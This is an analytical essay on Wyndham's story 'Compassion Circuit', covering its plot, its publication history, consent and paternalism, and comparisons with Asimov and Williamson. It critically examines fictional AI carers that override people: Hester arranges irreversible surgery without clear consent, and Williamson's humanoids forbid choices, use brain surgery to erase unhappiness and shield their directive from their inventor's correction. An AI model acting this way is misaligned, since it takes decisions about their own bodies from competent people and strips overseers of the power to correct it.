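# John Wyndham's "Compassion Circuit" and robot carers who harm through kindness

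## The story and its publication

"Compassion Circuit" is a short story by the British writer John Wyndham, first published in 1954. A husband buys his frail wife a household robot, a nursing model built to feel sorry for its patient and to refuse orders that would harm her. After four months of devoted care, the robot sends her to hospital for an operation, and she comes home as a living head on a machine body. Nobody in the story dies, the robot never rebels, and Wyndham gives no sign that its kindness is a pretence.

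Wyndham (1903–1969), born John Wyndham Parkes Lucas Beynon Harris, wrote under several combinations of his own names before the Second World War and almost always as John Wyndham after it. He is best known for his 1950s novels, especially *The Day of the Triffids* (1951) and *The Midwich Cuckoos* (1957). According to SF Encyclopedia's *Wyndham, John*, he probably had more readers in Britain and Australia than any other science-fiction author for about five years after the war. "Compassion Circuit" appeared between the novels *The Kraken Wakes* (1953) and *The Chrysalids* (1955).

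### Janet's unease, and the purchase of Hester

The story has seven scenes and takes up thirteen pages of *The Seeds of Time* (1956), Wyndham's own selection of his short fiction. It takes place at an unstated time in the future, in what is otherwise a comfortable 1950s suburb. The robots wait at table, drive cars more safely than people do, guide customers round shops, model dresses, and work on hospital wards and at the front desk. Nearly every house that Janet Shand visits has a domestic robot. Families count it their second or third most valuable possession, as women tend to rank it just above the car and men just below.

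Janet has no robot at home. Her friends think her "a nitwit or worse" for wearing herself out on housework that a robot could finish in a few hours a day, and her husband George is irritated to come home to a tired wife. Unlike the diehards, she will let a robot serve her in a restaurant, but she dislikes the thought of being alone with one and feeling uneasy in her own home. She puts this down to growing up in a house without robots. George thinks she is childishly afraid of them, which she denies.

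When the story opens, housework has put Janet in hospital. She takes two days to discover that her attendant, Nurse James, is a robot, another to get over the surprise, and two more to find out what a comfort a robot nurse can be. Her doctor, who had feared "a real neurosis", is relieved by her change of heart, but warns George that she will be back within a couple of months if she goes on as before. He recommends the Nurse James model for the house. It has a new kind of circuit that weighs each order against the good or harm it would do the patient, and it is expensive and hard to get. George frowns at the price, then reflects that most of their savings come from Janet's thrift.

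George hears the technical description, and the doctor sends him to settle "details of appearance and so on" with Janet, who has firm views on them. She wants a housemaid in a black silk dress, apron and cap, five feet ten, darkish blonde, and nice to look at but not so beautiful as to make her jealous. A cancelled order lets the doctor get a robot ahead of the waiting list. The suppliers add a set of domestic "pseudo-memory patterns" so that a machine designed for nursing can also keep house. The crate arrives the day after Janet does.

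Wyndham describes the unpacking at length, and the last scenes depend on it. George treats the robot as a new appliance. He reads aloud from the instruction book, tosses the packing on the floor because nobody in the family will have to sweep it up, and finds that the robot weighs about three times what he does. Janet kneels and touches its perfect face, which is "quite, quite cold". She tells herself it is only a big doll, but she feels nervous and vaguely guilty. When George starts to unbutton the robot's dress to reach the switches, she finds this indelicate and does it herself. She also decides she cannot go on saying "it" and names the robot Hester. Then she turns the switch, and Hester sits up, stands and wishes them both good day.

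### Four months, and the operation

The next scene opens four months later, and Hester has become a friend, "preferable company to many". The robot no longer wears the parlourmaid's outfit. The narrator, who called the robot "it" when it was on the kitchen floor, now says "she", as Janet does. Hester has had some faults. Once the robot could not stop walking in a circle, and once a vision error made it do everything a foot too far to the right. Janet thinks of these as indispositions, and of the mechanic who came to fix them as much like any other doctor.

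Janet's own health is failing. The doctor told her that morning that she is losing ground and must rest more, and she suspects he thinks she will fade away. She asks whether Hester thinks her a poor, weak thing. Hester says that she does, that all humans are, and that one must be sorry for them. They talk about how much easier it is to repair a robot's damaged limb than a person's, and Janet says she wishes only her arms or legs were at fault. She says she would rather die than go on so feebly, then cries and says she does not want to die. Hester picks her up, rocks her like a child and carries her upstairs to sleep. Janet feels the cold of the robot's arms through her dress and no longer minds it.

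The scene ends there, and Wyndham doesn't show what Hester proposed upstairs or how Janet answered. In the next scene, an hour or so after telephoning, George is at a hospital desk, where a reception robot with an expression of "professional sympathy" tells him that his house robot was quite right to send his wife in at once. The operation is provisionally scheduled for the next day and needs only his consent. He has tried to reach Janet's usual doctor, who is away, and he asks for the doctor in charge, who is out of the building. The robot tells him that the alternative is more weakness and more pain "before the end", and puts the chance of complete success at better than seventy per cent. George signs. He is allowed to look at Janet but not wake her, and he leaves a little comforted by the smile on her sleeping face. The reception robot is the only member of the hospital staff Wyndham shows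 talking to him.

The hospital says by telephone that the operation has gone well. For several days George rings to ask for a visit and is kindly refused. On the fifth day he learns that Janet is already on her way home, though he had expected to wait weeks. He buys roses and breaks half a dozen traffic regulations on the way home.

Janet is in bed with the sheet drawn up to a bandage round her neck. She anxiously asks George whether Hester has told him. She says that Hester sent her and that she had wanted to be strong, but that she did not mean it, or does not think she did. George smiles, tells her to take it easy and feels under the bedclothes for her hand, which is dreadfully cold. He runs his fingers up her arm, throws back the covers, lays his palm over her heart and snatches it away. The voice that calls after him comes from what Wyndham calls "Janet's head on the pillows". He runs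 from the room, misses the top step in the dark and falls down the whole flight of stairs.

Hester finds George in the hall and examines him gently. His injuries disturb the robot's compassion circuit "very greatly". Without moving him, Hester telephones for an ambulance and reports several compound fractures, probably a broken back, and no apparent head injury. The reader hears only Hester's half of the call. The robot says "Yes, much better" in reply to something said at the other end, since George would be crippled for life even if he recovered. Hester asks for the ambulance to bring the consent form and says there will be no difficulty about it, because his wife will sign.

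Wyndham never describes the machine body or has anyone name the operation. The reader works it out when George does, as he touches Janet and feels the same coldness she found in the packing case. Because so much goes unstated, the ending is easy to misremember. Janet keeps her own head, and her speech in bed is hesitant, frightened and recognisably hers. George is still alive when the story ends, though Hester warns that there may not be much time, and the last lines suggest that he will have the same operation.

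The fan-written TV Tropes page *John Wyndham* makes a different mistake. In its summary, the patient disagrees with the robot's plan and the robot carries it out anyway, with its own appendages. The text contains no such refusal. The hospital operates, with George's signature on the form, and Janet's few sentences afterwards describe a confused sort of wish.

### From newspaper to anthology

The story seems to have first appeared in a newspaper. Science Fiction Awards Database's *John Wyndham* lists it in the *Sunday Chronicle*, a British paper, on 29 August 1954. Wyndham's loose press cuttings, which include tearsheets of his stories, begin on the same day, according to the University of Liverpool's catalogue entry for his papers, *Wyndham 9/2/1*. This is only faint support, because the entry does not say what the earliest cutting is. The American magazine *Fantastic Universe* ran the story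 in December 1954, and SF Encyclopedia cites this printing.

The story appeared in a British magazine the following spring. FantLab's *New Worlds Science Fiction, May 1955* lists "Compassion Circuit" on page 32 of issue 35, with a profile of Wyndham inside the front cover. Wyndham had helped found the magazine's publisher, Nova Publications, in 1948, had chaired its board until 1954 and was still a board member.

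Two collections reprinted the story in 1956, *The Seeds of Time* from Michael Joseph in London and *Tales of Gooseflesh and Laughter*, a paperback from Ballantine in New York. Groff Conklin chose it for *13 Great Stories of Science Fiction* (1960), and Kingsley Amis and Robert Conquest chose it for the fourth of their *Spectrum* anthologies (1965). Studienet's *Perspectives*, a Danish study guide to the story, gives the year of first publication as 1956 instead of 1954.

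Records conflict on which volume of *Spectrum* contains the story. The Science Fiction Awards Database puts it in *Spectrum V* (1966). The contents lists in *Books : reviews*, a reader's catalogue on a University of York website, have it in the fourth volume and not the fifth, and an August 1965 review of the fourth volume mentions it by name, so the database is almost certainly wrong.

The story has stayed in print mainly through *The Seeds of Time*. Author Wars' *Compassion Circuit* lists more than a dozen Penguin printings of that book, at prices from half a crown to £8.99. The most recent selection with the story is *Logical Fantasy*, which Subterranean Press published in April 2024, according to Telltale Books.

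### "A neo-Gothick trifle"

Wyndham's one comment on the story is in the foreword to *The Seeds of Time*. He complains that magazine publishers had confined science fiction to cliff-hanging adventure, as though nothing else would sell. He describes the book's stories as "virtually experiments", made over fifteen years, in fitting science-fiction ideas to different styles of short story. "Chronoclasm" is his romantic comedy and "Pawley's Peepholes" his satirical farce. He calls "Compassion Circuit" "the short horror-story" and wonders whether one might call it "a neo-Gothick trifle".

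The mock-antique *k* suggests that he did not mean the label too solemnly, but the label describes the story's construction well. Without the electronics, the story still has an invalid wife, an unusually strong servant, a body under a sheet and a fall down a dark staircase. The label also affects how far the story can be read as an argument. Wyndham was trying out a form, and the foreword says nothing about robots as a coming danger. His stated theme for the whole collection is "I wonder what might happen if. . . ?" Any lesson about machines has to come from the plot, not from his comments on it.

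In the book, "Compassion Circuit" comes immediately after "Dumb Martian", in which an Earthman buys a Martian wife, never learns to read her expression, and dies because he underestimated her. In both stories a man pays for a companion and fails to find out what she is thinking. Lellie, the Martian, has every reason to wish her buyer dead, whereas Hester is sorry for everyone in the house.

Critics have mostly dealt with "Compassion Circuit" in passing. The Kirkus Reviews notice of *Spectrum IV* (1965), the Amis and Conquest anthology, ranks it among the book's best pieces and calls it "an exploration of life among the robots", which describes only the first half of the story. SF Encyclopedia credits Wyndham with "a mature treatment of Robots" and uses the story to illustrate his skill at turning science-fiction situations into tales of "comfortingly realized character", however prickly the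 subject. "Comfortingly" is an odd word for a story with this ending, but it partly fits Wyndham's method, because the domestic comfort is real and the horror grows out of it. The same entry finds his novella "Consider Her Ways", about a future society without men, almost certainly of greater interest.

The Publishers Weekly review of *Logical Fantasy*, the 2024 selection of Wyndham's stories, does not discuss "Compassion Circuit", but one of its remarks applies closely to the story. The book's introduction praises Wyndham's strong female characters, and the reviewer suggests that this may overstate how much agency present-day readers will find in them. Janet chooses the robot's hair colour and names it Hester, but George and the doctor pick the model, and Hester decides when Janet goes to hospital.

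On its page for a 2014 reissue of *The Seeds of Time*, Penguin advertises the story with a joke about a robot with "an overactive compassion circuit". "Overactive" implies a fault, but Wyndham mentions none in the circuit. The two breakdowns he describes affected Hester's walking and eyesight, and the mechanic dealt with them.

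## How the compassion circuit decides

### The rule as the doctor gives it

Janet's doctor gives the only technical account of the compassion circuit, in one long sentence recommending the model to George. A normal robot obeys any direct order at once, but the Nurse James model first weighs how far carrying out the order would help or harm the patient. It obeys if the order is beneficial, "or at least harmless", and otherwise refuses.

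Wyndham gives no examples, but a hospital would have good reason to want a robot nurse that can refuse orders. A diabetic may ask it for a box of chocolates, or a visitor may tell it to skip an injection. The doctor adds that these robots are wonderful at looking after children, who also give many orders that a carer shouldn't follow.

The doctor doesn't say what counts as a benefit or over what period to judge it. Janet's wishes have no special standing, because her orders go through the same test as anyone else's, even when they concern her own body. The test covers only effects on the patient, so on the doctor's wording an order that hurt George but left Janet unharmed would pass.

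The circuit weighs only orders, so its rule is a veto. If it misjudged a case, it would either block a harmless order or let through a harmful one that an ordinary robot would have obeyed anyway. The rule therefore can't make a robot send anyone to hospital, though it can make one less obliging than the ordinary model.

### From veto to goal

The ordinary robots in the story wait for orders. The two that deliver Hester's crate ask whether they should unpack it, and when Janet says no, they leave it in the outhouse. Two more, on loan from the neighbours, carry it into the kitchen and go away.

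Hester carries Janet up to bed without being asked, telling her on the way not to think about dying or cry, and then sends her to hospital.

The doctor's rule could explain what Hester does to Janet, but not what she does to George. In the conversation that Wyndham leaves out, Janet may have asked Hester to make her strong, and Hester could have taken this as an order, judged it beneficial and obeyed. George is not the patient and gives no order, yet his injuries from the fall disturb the circuit, and Hester sets about getting him the same operation. A household machine ought to call an ambulance for an injured man, but the doctor's rule doesn't explain even that call, let alone the operation.

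So the name "compassion circuit" covers two mechanisms. The doctor describes a circuit that receives orders and lets some of them through, while Hester describes one that reacts to suffering, and the reaction leads to action. Hester's pity in the talk before the operation was already for *all* humans, including George, so its extension to him is not a late malfunction.

Wyndham never explains how the circuit's veto over orders became a goal, but there are at least two possible explanations. The first is that the circuit needs some estimate of what is good for the patient in order to judge an order. The robot could just as easily apply that estimate to actions nobody has ordered, and then do whichever scores best. The second is that the makers presumably gave this model a standing instruction to look after the patient, because a nurse who waited for an order before straightening each pillow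 would be useless. That would explain what happens to Janet, but it doesn't fit what happens to George well, unless the extra housekeeping patterns put the whole family in Hester's care.

Weighing seems the better guess, since it needs little beyond the parts the doctor describes. It also needs something to prompt the robot to act, and the only candidate in the text is the disturbance Hester reports.

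Once the robot has a goal of its own, the veto works against the patient. Suppose Janet had ordered Hester not to send her to hospital. The circuit would weigh the order, and if Hester had already judged the operation beneficial, she would count the order as harmful and refuse it. The veto only makes an ordinary robot more cautious, but here it would take away Janet's means of stopping Hester. Janet never gives such an order in the story.

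### Hester's argument about human frailty

Hester is open about her reasoning. After agreeing that Janet is a poor, weak thing, she states most of her argument.

Hester's reasoning begins with the different origins of people and robots. "We were designed: you were just accidental", she says, and she calls this a misfortune, not a fault. This kind remark explains why she pities people instead of blaming them. It also explains why she has no reason to think that changing the human body would lose anything, since in her view nobody chose how it is arranged.

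Hester then compares robot bodies with human ones. Robots are stronger, don't need frequent sleep, don't grow old, and don't have to carry about "an unreliable chemical factory". A broken part doesn't hurt and is easy to replace. Robots have to learn human words such as pain, suffering, unhappiness and weariness, and these don't seem to her useful things to have.

She then says that a robot with a crushed arm can have a new one in a few minutes, while a person suffers for a long time and ends up with a faulty arm at best. But people have learned from designing robots how to make artificial limbs that are much stronger and better than natural ones. She tells Janet, who didn't know, that surgeons can graft these on, and argues that it would therefore be "much more sensible" to replace a weak arm or leg at once.

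Hester argues only for replacing weak arms and legs. She leaves out the short step from there to replacing a weak heart, and Janet is weak all over. Janet supplies part of that step herself when she says she doesn't think she would hesitate if only her limbs were at fault. The operation keeps her head, and Hester's report on George also mentions that his head seems undamaged, so the robots evidently consider the head the part that matters, though nobody in the story argues for that either.

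Much of this is true, at least in Wyndham's imagined future. Robots there are stronger and easier to mend, and Janet is failing. The remark about pain is weaker, since people learn from pain that something is wrong with them, though Janet has known that about herself for some time.

The larger problem is that Hester compares bodies as one would compare appliances, by strength, stamina, reliability and ease of repair. She leaves out that Janet's body is also how she and George hold each other. When Janet asks whether Hester would rather be herself than Janet, Hester says "Certainly", and she seems to assume that what suits a robot would suit Janet too. Sympathetic people also make the mistake of assuming that what suits them would suit someone else.

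Hester knows how people feel about their bodies. Straight after saying that replacement would be more sensible, she adds that people don't seem to want it "if they can possibly keep the old ones". She is right, but she treats this preference as a lapse of good sense. Teaching her more about human preferences would therefore not have helped, because she gives no weight to what she already knows.

Janet hears all this but misses the warning. She would once have told herself that the remarks came from the compassion circuit. After four months, she treats them the way she might treat a foreigner's remarks, and goes on to talk about her own health.

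### A worked example

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on that missing weight. All the numbers here are invented except the hospital's "better than seventy-per-cent" chance of complete success, which is treated as exactly 70%.

Suppose that keeping her body would cost Janet 100 units of suffering. The operation costs her nothing if it succeeds. If it fails, it costs 100, so that she is no better and no worse off than she would have been without it. On average the operation then costs

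0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 100 = 30.

Since 30 is much less than 100, a robot that wanted to spare Janet suffering would send her to hospital.

Now let *L* be the loss to Janet, after a successful operation, of living in a body she did not want. The average cost becomes

0.7 × *L* + 0.3 × 100 = 30 + 0.7*L*,

which is below 100 only while *L* is below 100. With *L* at 50 the operation costs 65 and is still worth having. With *L* at 150 it costs 135, and Janet would do better to stay as she is. Hester's remark about limbs amounts to setting *L* at zero.

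The hospital's seventy per cent chance of "complete success" doesn't affect where the line falls if a failed operation leaves Janet where she would have been anyway. The decision then depends on whether a successful operation would leave her better off, which depends on *L*. The odds do matter if failure is worse than going without. If the harm from failure is set at 200, for instance, *L* has to be below about 57. But Janet suffers the loss *L* even when the operation is a complete success.

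None of this proves that the operation was a mistake. A woman who expects to fade away might well put *L* below 100 and gladly take the machine body. Hester's actions don't prove that she sets *L* at exactly zero, either, because she would do the same for any value under 100. The evidence for zero is what she says about people who keep their old limbs. Her method is flawed because it fixes *L* without asking Janet, the only person who can say how large it is.

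### Asimov's robots and Williamson's humanoids

Other science-fiction writers had already given their robots rules for protecting people. The best known are the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov first set out in full in *Runaround* (1942). Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, "through inaction", allow one to come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. Under the Third, it must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the other two.

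In the story the laws act as pressures of varying strength. Two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool where corrosive gas would damage it. They gave the order casually, so it exerts only weak pressure, and the makers gave this expensive model an unusually strong sense of self-preservation. The two pressures balance at a certain distance from the pool, and Speedy keeps circling it there. One of the engineers, Powell, stops this by walking out into deadly sunlight, so that the First Law will override the other two.

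It works on Speedy and also on the old robot that carried Powell there. The makers had forbidden this type to move without a rider, but it starts towards him anyway and keeps coming when he orders it to stay away and to stop. It does this because the inaction clause turns a ban on harming people into a duty to rescue them, which no order can cancel. The robot is overriding a man who knows more than it does about his own safety. Powell gave the order because he has come too far for the slow old robot to get him back in time, and only Speedy can save him.

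Asimov's rule thus includes the goal that the doctor's rule lacks, and Hester acts as though her circuit had an inaction clause too. The Three Laws don't define harm or give anyone the right to accept it. This causes no problem in *Runaround*, because anyone would count roasting to death as a harm. Hester comes close to counting an ordinary human body as one. The First Law does forbid injury outright, so removing a woman's body would at least conflict with it. The compassion circuit instead weighs harm against benefit, so it can allow a very large injury for the sake of a larger gain.

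Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" is closer to "Compassion Circuit". *Astounding Science Fiction* printed it in 1947, seven years before Hester appeared. Its humanoids are small black machines controlled by one distant brain. Their only rule is the Prime Directive, "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." The wording doesn't rank serving, obeying and guarding, but in practice the humanoids put guarding first. When a salesman named Underhill tells a humanoid that he would rather run his own business and take care of himself, it replies that the Directive makes this impossible. The humanoids also share Hester's view of the human body, and call themselves superior because they are made of metal and plastic while Underhill is mostly water.

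Stoddard (2006), in *Perfect Servants*, argues that Asimov and Williamson started from the same basic rules and reached opposite results because of their politics, with Asimov favouring a planned economy and Williamson fearing for individual freedom. Calling the rules the same is too strong, since only Asimov's are ranked. But Asimov's old robot on Mercury supports the comparison, because it ignores a man's orders to keep him safe, as Williamson's humanoids do. Williamson mainly had to lower the level of danger at which this happens. In the complete text, reprinted in the anthology *Doorway Into Time*, the humanoids take away kitchen knives, driving, novels about unhappy people, and sweets, because being even slightly overweight shortens life.

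Stoddard also points out that the humanoids protect themselves, because a wrecked humanoid could not serve anyone. This is another goal that the Directive doesn't state, but one can work out how it follows from the Directive. Nothing in Wyndham's text similarly explains how Hester goes from refusing orders to arranging operations.

The humanoids' inventor, Sledge, eventually realizes that he left out people's freedom to risk their lives, "to choose and take the consequences", and wants to change the Directive to allow it. He can't, because he built the machines to protect the Directive from human interference, including his own. He also exempted himself from their care, but he ranked that exemption below the Directive, so they set it aside when he becomes a threat.

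The humanoids do notice when people hate the life that the Directive gives them, and they treat the unhappiness with drugs, hypnosis and brain surgery. Sledge ends the story in a hospital bed with a bandaged head, cheerful, admiring the humanoids and unable to remember that he invented them. In the worked example's terms, Hester leaves *L* out of the sum, whereas the humanoids remove it from the patient. Hester's operation leaves Janet's brain unchanged, so Janet comes home still able to be unhappy about what has happened to her.

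## Consent, and whether Janet was harmed

When Janet comes home she can still talk about the operation, but nearly all she manages to say is that she is unsure whether she agreed to it. Hospitals are supposed to confirm a patient's consent before they operate.

### What makes an agreement count

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a patient gives informed consent when she can make the decision, has received a full explanation, understands it and agrees freely. She agrees to a particular act under a particular description, so consent to one procedure isn't consent to another. If she changes her mind, her earlier agreement no longer counts, however often she gave it. The requirement gets stricter as an intervention becomes riskier, more drastic, more private or more dependent on the patient's own values. An operation that replaces everything below the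 neck is extreme in all these respects.

The doctrine of informed consent was still gaining ground in the 1950s. In July 1954, the year the story was first printed, Lord Justice Denning excused a surgeon who had told a woman that an operation carried no risk to her voice, though he knew of a slight one. According to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, Denning reasoned that the surgeon had lied for the patient's own good, because it was vital not to upset her beforehand, and that the law did not condemn him. In *Chatterton v Gerson* (1980), Mr Justice Bristow held that failing to explain the general nature of an operation invalidates the patient's consent. British doctors have had a duty to discuss whichever risks matter to the particular patient only since the Montgomery ruling of 2015, according to *Is Consent-GPT valid?* (Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025). Soothing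 vagueness at the hospital desk was fairly ordinary in 1954, which may be why George doesn't notice it.

### What Janet agreed to

Before Hester carries her upstairs, Janet makes several remarks that a literal-minded listener could take as agreement. She says she doesn't think she would hesitate if only her arms or legs were at fault. She also says she would "rather anything than go on feebly like this" and would sooner die. As Hester holds her, Janet says "you know what I ought to do".

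The remark about limbs concerns a different operation, which Janet mentions only to regret that it wouldn't help her. "Anything" is even weaker evidence of consent. Taking it as permission would be too literal, since people who say they would do anything rarely mean to include things they have never heard of, and Janet has only just learned that surgeons can graft on an artificial arm. She never takes back "anything", but she soon takes back the part about dying, which gives a listener good reason to check whether she meant the rest.

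"You know what I ought to do" comes closest to real authorization, because it could mean that Janet is leaving the decision to Hester. Bioethicists usually distrust such blanket permission and press patients to decide matters as they arise. Janet could also just be expressing gratitude because she feels comforted.

Something more definite presumably happened upstairs, since Janet later says that she didn't mean "it". She could best explain what that was, but George interrupts her twice, first at "Hester said" to tell her to take it easy, and a moment later to remark on her cold hand. So the reader never learns whether Hester told Janet that she would keep only her head. Janet's own statement, "I don't think I really understood", is hesitant but hard to dismiss.

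Janet's consent is stronger on capacity and freedom from pressure. She was tired and tearful, but nothing suggests that she had lost the ability to decide, and nobody threatened her. Having no good alternative doesn't make her consent involuntary either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if it did, a dying patient could not validly accept an unpleasant drug that would save her life. However, Janet lacked time and had nobody besides Hester to talk to.

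### The two forms

Normally somebody else consents for an adult only when she can't decide for herself. Janet is asleep and the operation is not until the next day, so the hospital could wait for her to wake up. Yet the reception robot asks George for his consent and advises him not to wake her. Nobody mentions Janet signing anything herself.

George asks whether the operation is absolutely necessary. The robot nods and tells him how Janet will decline without it, and he signs with a shaky hand. He asks about her chances only after signing. He never asks what the surgeons are going to do, and the robot doesn't tell him. Under Bristow's test, that omission would invalidate a patient's consent, and it is hard to see why a husband's consent should still be valid.

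The form may, however, have described the operation, since George gazes at the paper "without seeing it" after signing. Some philosophers think a fair opportunity to understand is enough for consent, even if the person doesn't take it. But doctors who discover that a patient has misunderstood a serious risk should make some effort to explain it again, and George's daze would not have been hard to notice.

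The consent for George's own operation is even more doubtful. Hester promises the ambulance service that his wife will sign the form, though nobody has asked Janet yet. If George is unconscious, Janet may well be the right person to decide for him, and she knows more about the operation than any other patient or relative in the story. But she ought to decide as he would want, and the best available evidence of that is his reaction moments earlier, when he put his hand on a machine body, shrieked "NO!" and ran from the room. He was reacting to what had happened to his wife, not refusing surgery for himself, but this is still some evidence that he would not want the operation.

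### The missing doctors

A human doctor saw Janet on the day she broke down in front of Hester. He told her to rest more and, as far as she reports, didn't suggest an operation. When George wants a doctor's opinion, he can't reach either this doctor or the one in charge at the hospital, and everything he learns before he signs comes from a robot. The reception robot tells him that Janet "has been examined" without saying who examined her.

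The operation may be an accepted treatment that the Shands happen not to have heard of. When the hospital telephones the next day, George hears that the doctors are "perfectly satisfied". Hester says that people worked out how to make the artificial limbs, and the ambulance service apparently has a consent form ready for a case like George's. On this reading, Hester would have referred a failing patient to specialists, as a good nurse does, and any complaint would be against the medical profession as well. Wyndham leaves open both this reading and the one in which robots have taken over the hospital.

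A robot handles the paperwork, which may affect whether the consent is valid. Allen and colleagues note that, on many philosophical accounts, a machine cannot "take" consent because it cannot bear moral responsibility, so a clinician has to remain answerable for it. They also gave 376 people in Britain the same transcript of a conversation before gallbladder surgery, telling each person that the patient had been talking to either the surgeon, a junior doctor or an AI system. In every version the surgeon checked the consent form before operating. About 88 per cent of those in the AI group agreed at least somewhat that the consent was valid, compared with 98 per cent in the surgeon group.

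A much bigger difference appeared when the researchers asked whether the patient could justifiably sue over a complication. On a scale of 0 to 100, the median answer in the AI group was 20 if the patient had been told about the risk beforehand and 81 if not. In the surgeon group, the medians were 10 and 75. Whether the patient had been told affected the answers far more than whether the AI or the surgeon was responsible for telling them. George could also complain that the reception desk didn't tell him about the risk, and that he never meets the human who is supposed to check the form.

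### Is Janet better off?

Bad consent doesn't show that the operation was bad for Janet. The case for Hester runs like this:

1. Without the operation, Janet would have grown weaker and had more pain before she died.
2. She has survived it with her mind intact.
3. She now has the strength she wanted.
4. So she is better off.

Janet's decline seems real, since her doctor told her she was losing ground. It is less clear that she had to choose between a machine body and a painful death. Nobody mentions a smaller operation, such as one on her heart, though surgeons who can attach a head to a machine could presumably perform one. We also don't know how long she had left, because the reception robot's "before the end" could mean weeks or many years of rest.

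Janet says only a few sentences in bed, but they all support the claim that her mind is intact. She knows George, remembers how she felt and worries about what he will think. This also weakens Hester's case a little, because a woman whose mind is intact can miss her body.

The reader has to take Janet's strength on trust, because she lies in bed while George falls downstairs, and Hester goes to him. Just before she cried, Janet was worrying about "poor George" and what sort of life he had with an invalid. She wanted to be strong partly for the sake of her marriage, but now her husband snatches his hand away from her. If that lasts, the operation has damaged one of the things she wanted the strength for.

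Concluding that Janet is "better off" also leaves out whatever her old body was worth to her. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls one's body "irreplaceable and inescapable". He can leave a house he dislikes, but "I cannot move from my body." Janet has moved from hers, presumably with no way back. She already looks anxious before George finds her cold hand, so her doubts aren't simply a response to his horror. She may only be dreading his reaction, but she doesn't sound like someone who has got what she wanted.

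Hester's defender can reasonably reply that five days is far too soon to judge, because horror fades. In the story, Janet at first disliked being alone with robots, but after four months she no longer minded the cold of Hester's arms. George might get used to a cold hand in the same way. Real people live contentedly with artificial hips and transplanted kidneys, and some of them must have found the idea repellent at first. Even Hester complains only that people won't give up their old limbs while they can keep them, which implies that they accept new ones when they have to.

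Janet would probably adjust to some extent. Her brain is untouched, so if she said a year later that she was glad, that would be far better evidence than the cheerfulness of Williamson's Sledge after brain surgery. But her operation differs from replacing a hip or a kidney, which leaves the rest of the patient alone and which the patient usually knows about beforehand. Nobody can fully grasp in advance an experience that will change their values, and if they approve of it afterwards, they are judging it by somewhat different values. Some philosophers think that consent to such an experience can still be valid if the patient knows how little she can foresee and wants to go ahead anyway. Nobody told Janet even that she would wake up in a machine, though they could have.

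So Janet may turn out to be better off. The story stops too early to tell.

### Being wrong about her good, and deciding it for her

Even if Hester was right and Janet is happy within the year, Hester may still have wronged her. Paternalism means overriding or bypassing a person's choice for that person's own good, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paternalism* requires only that the paternalist act without the person's consent. The person need not have refused, and may not even know what is happening. Janet's failure to object therefore doesn't clear Hester of paternalism.

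In *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, Darwall (2006) imagines parents who press their middle-aged daughter to eat her broccoli. They may be right that she would be healthier for it, even allowing for her annoyance. Darwall's main objection is that pressing her is "a failure of respect", because an adult has the authority to make such choices herself. If she were a small child, her parents could properly consider only her welfare. In Wyndham's story, Hester rocks the adult Janet "as if she were a child", and Janet answers "obediently".

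A robot with better judgement would not necessarily avoid this wrong. Studienet's *Themes and message* reads the story as a lesson that artificial minds can never truly understand human emotions and so shouldn't make major decisions. That lesson covers mistakes about what is good for Janet, but it misses a distinction that Groll (2012) draws in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*. Bob needs a feeding tube after a stroke, understands the risks and refuses it. Carl also needs one and refuses, but he is too confused to weigh the decision. Carl's surrogate might leave him alone because forcing the tube on him would do more harm than good. His wish then counts as one part of his welfare, even if it tips the balance. Bob's refusal settles the matter whether or not it is good for him.

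The compassion circuit can only treat people as Carl is treated, with their wishes counted as facts about their welfare. Even if it knew exactly how much Janet would hate a machine body and weighed that correctly, it would still be treating a competent woman this way. It would not help much if Janet had secretly wanted the operation all along. Groll describes a woman who pays off a friend's debts without considering whether he would like it. He does want her to, but her attitude is still paternalistic. Similarly, if Hester would have sent Janet to hospital whatever Janet said, Janet's agreement was a lucky coincidence.

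Some people separate the two wrongs less sharply. If being free to run one's own life is part of what makes it go well, taking a decision away from someone in itself leaves her worse off in one respect. Fox (2019) accepts that paternalism can be insulting but thinks the insult is ordinary disrespect, which people show each other in many other ways. For Fox, part of what sets paternalism apart is that it intrudes on areas people normally control for themselves. A person's own body is among the clearest examples of such an area.

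Some philosophers would also defend Hester outright. A "soft" paternalist steps in only to make sure a person knows what she is doing, and then abides by her choice. Sending Janet to hospital would pass that test if somebody there had explained the operation and accepted her answer. A "hard" paternalist thinks it can sometimes be right to overrule even an informed choice, and the case for doing so is strong when a woman will otherwise die.

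The story doesn't show the scene upstairs, so we can't conclude that Hester decided for Janet. Hester may have explained everything and been ready to accept a refusal. It is much clearer that she decides for George. Given his injuries, the operation might do him even more good than it did his wife, but Hester never asks for his views, and she promises Janet's signature before the ambulance sets out.

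## Which kind of AI failure the story shows

Hardly anyone seems to have read "Compassion Circuit" as a warning about AI. The Danish study guide from Studienet comes closest, with its message that artificial minds can never truly understand people. It also suggests comparing the story with self-driving cars, whose makers must decide what the car should do in an accident.

No AI-safety researcher appears to have written about the story. In *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, Christian (2025) uses ideas from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, to discuss two other stories about mechanical carers, E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" and Ray Bradbury's "The Veldt". Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, describes a "compassion / spite circuit" in the human brain, but the phrase is his own and he doesn't mention Wyndham. Reading the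 story as a case of AI risk is therefore an analogy, and there is no sign that the story influenced the field.

Hester is an unusual case. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which catalogues robots' decisions in fiction, gives "lacks empathy" as a reason for 18.4 per cent of the problematic decisions. Its examples include a film in which robots treat people as raw material. Hester has plenty of sympathy, which leads to the operation.

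The study guide's lesson doesn't fit Hester well. She knows that people want to keep their old limbs, but gives that preference no weight. In the guide's defence, Hester has only learned the word "pain" and never felt any, so she may not truly understand Janet. But a robot that did feel pain might be even keener to get Janet out of her failing body.

### Literalism

Literalism means carrying out the words of a request instead of what the speaker meant. Folk tales about three wishes usually depend on it, and Janet sounds a little like a character in one when she says she had wanted to be strong but hadn't meant it.

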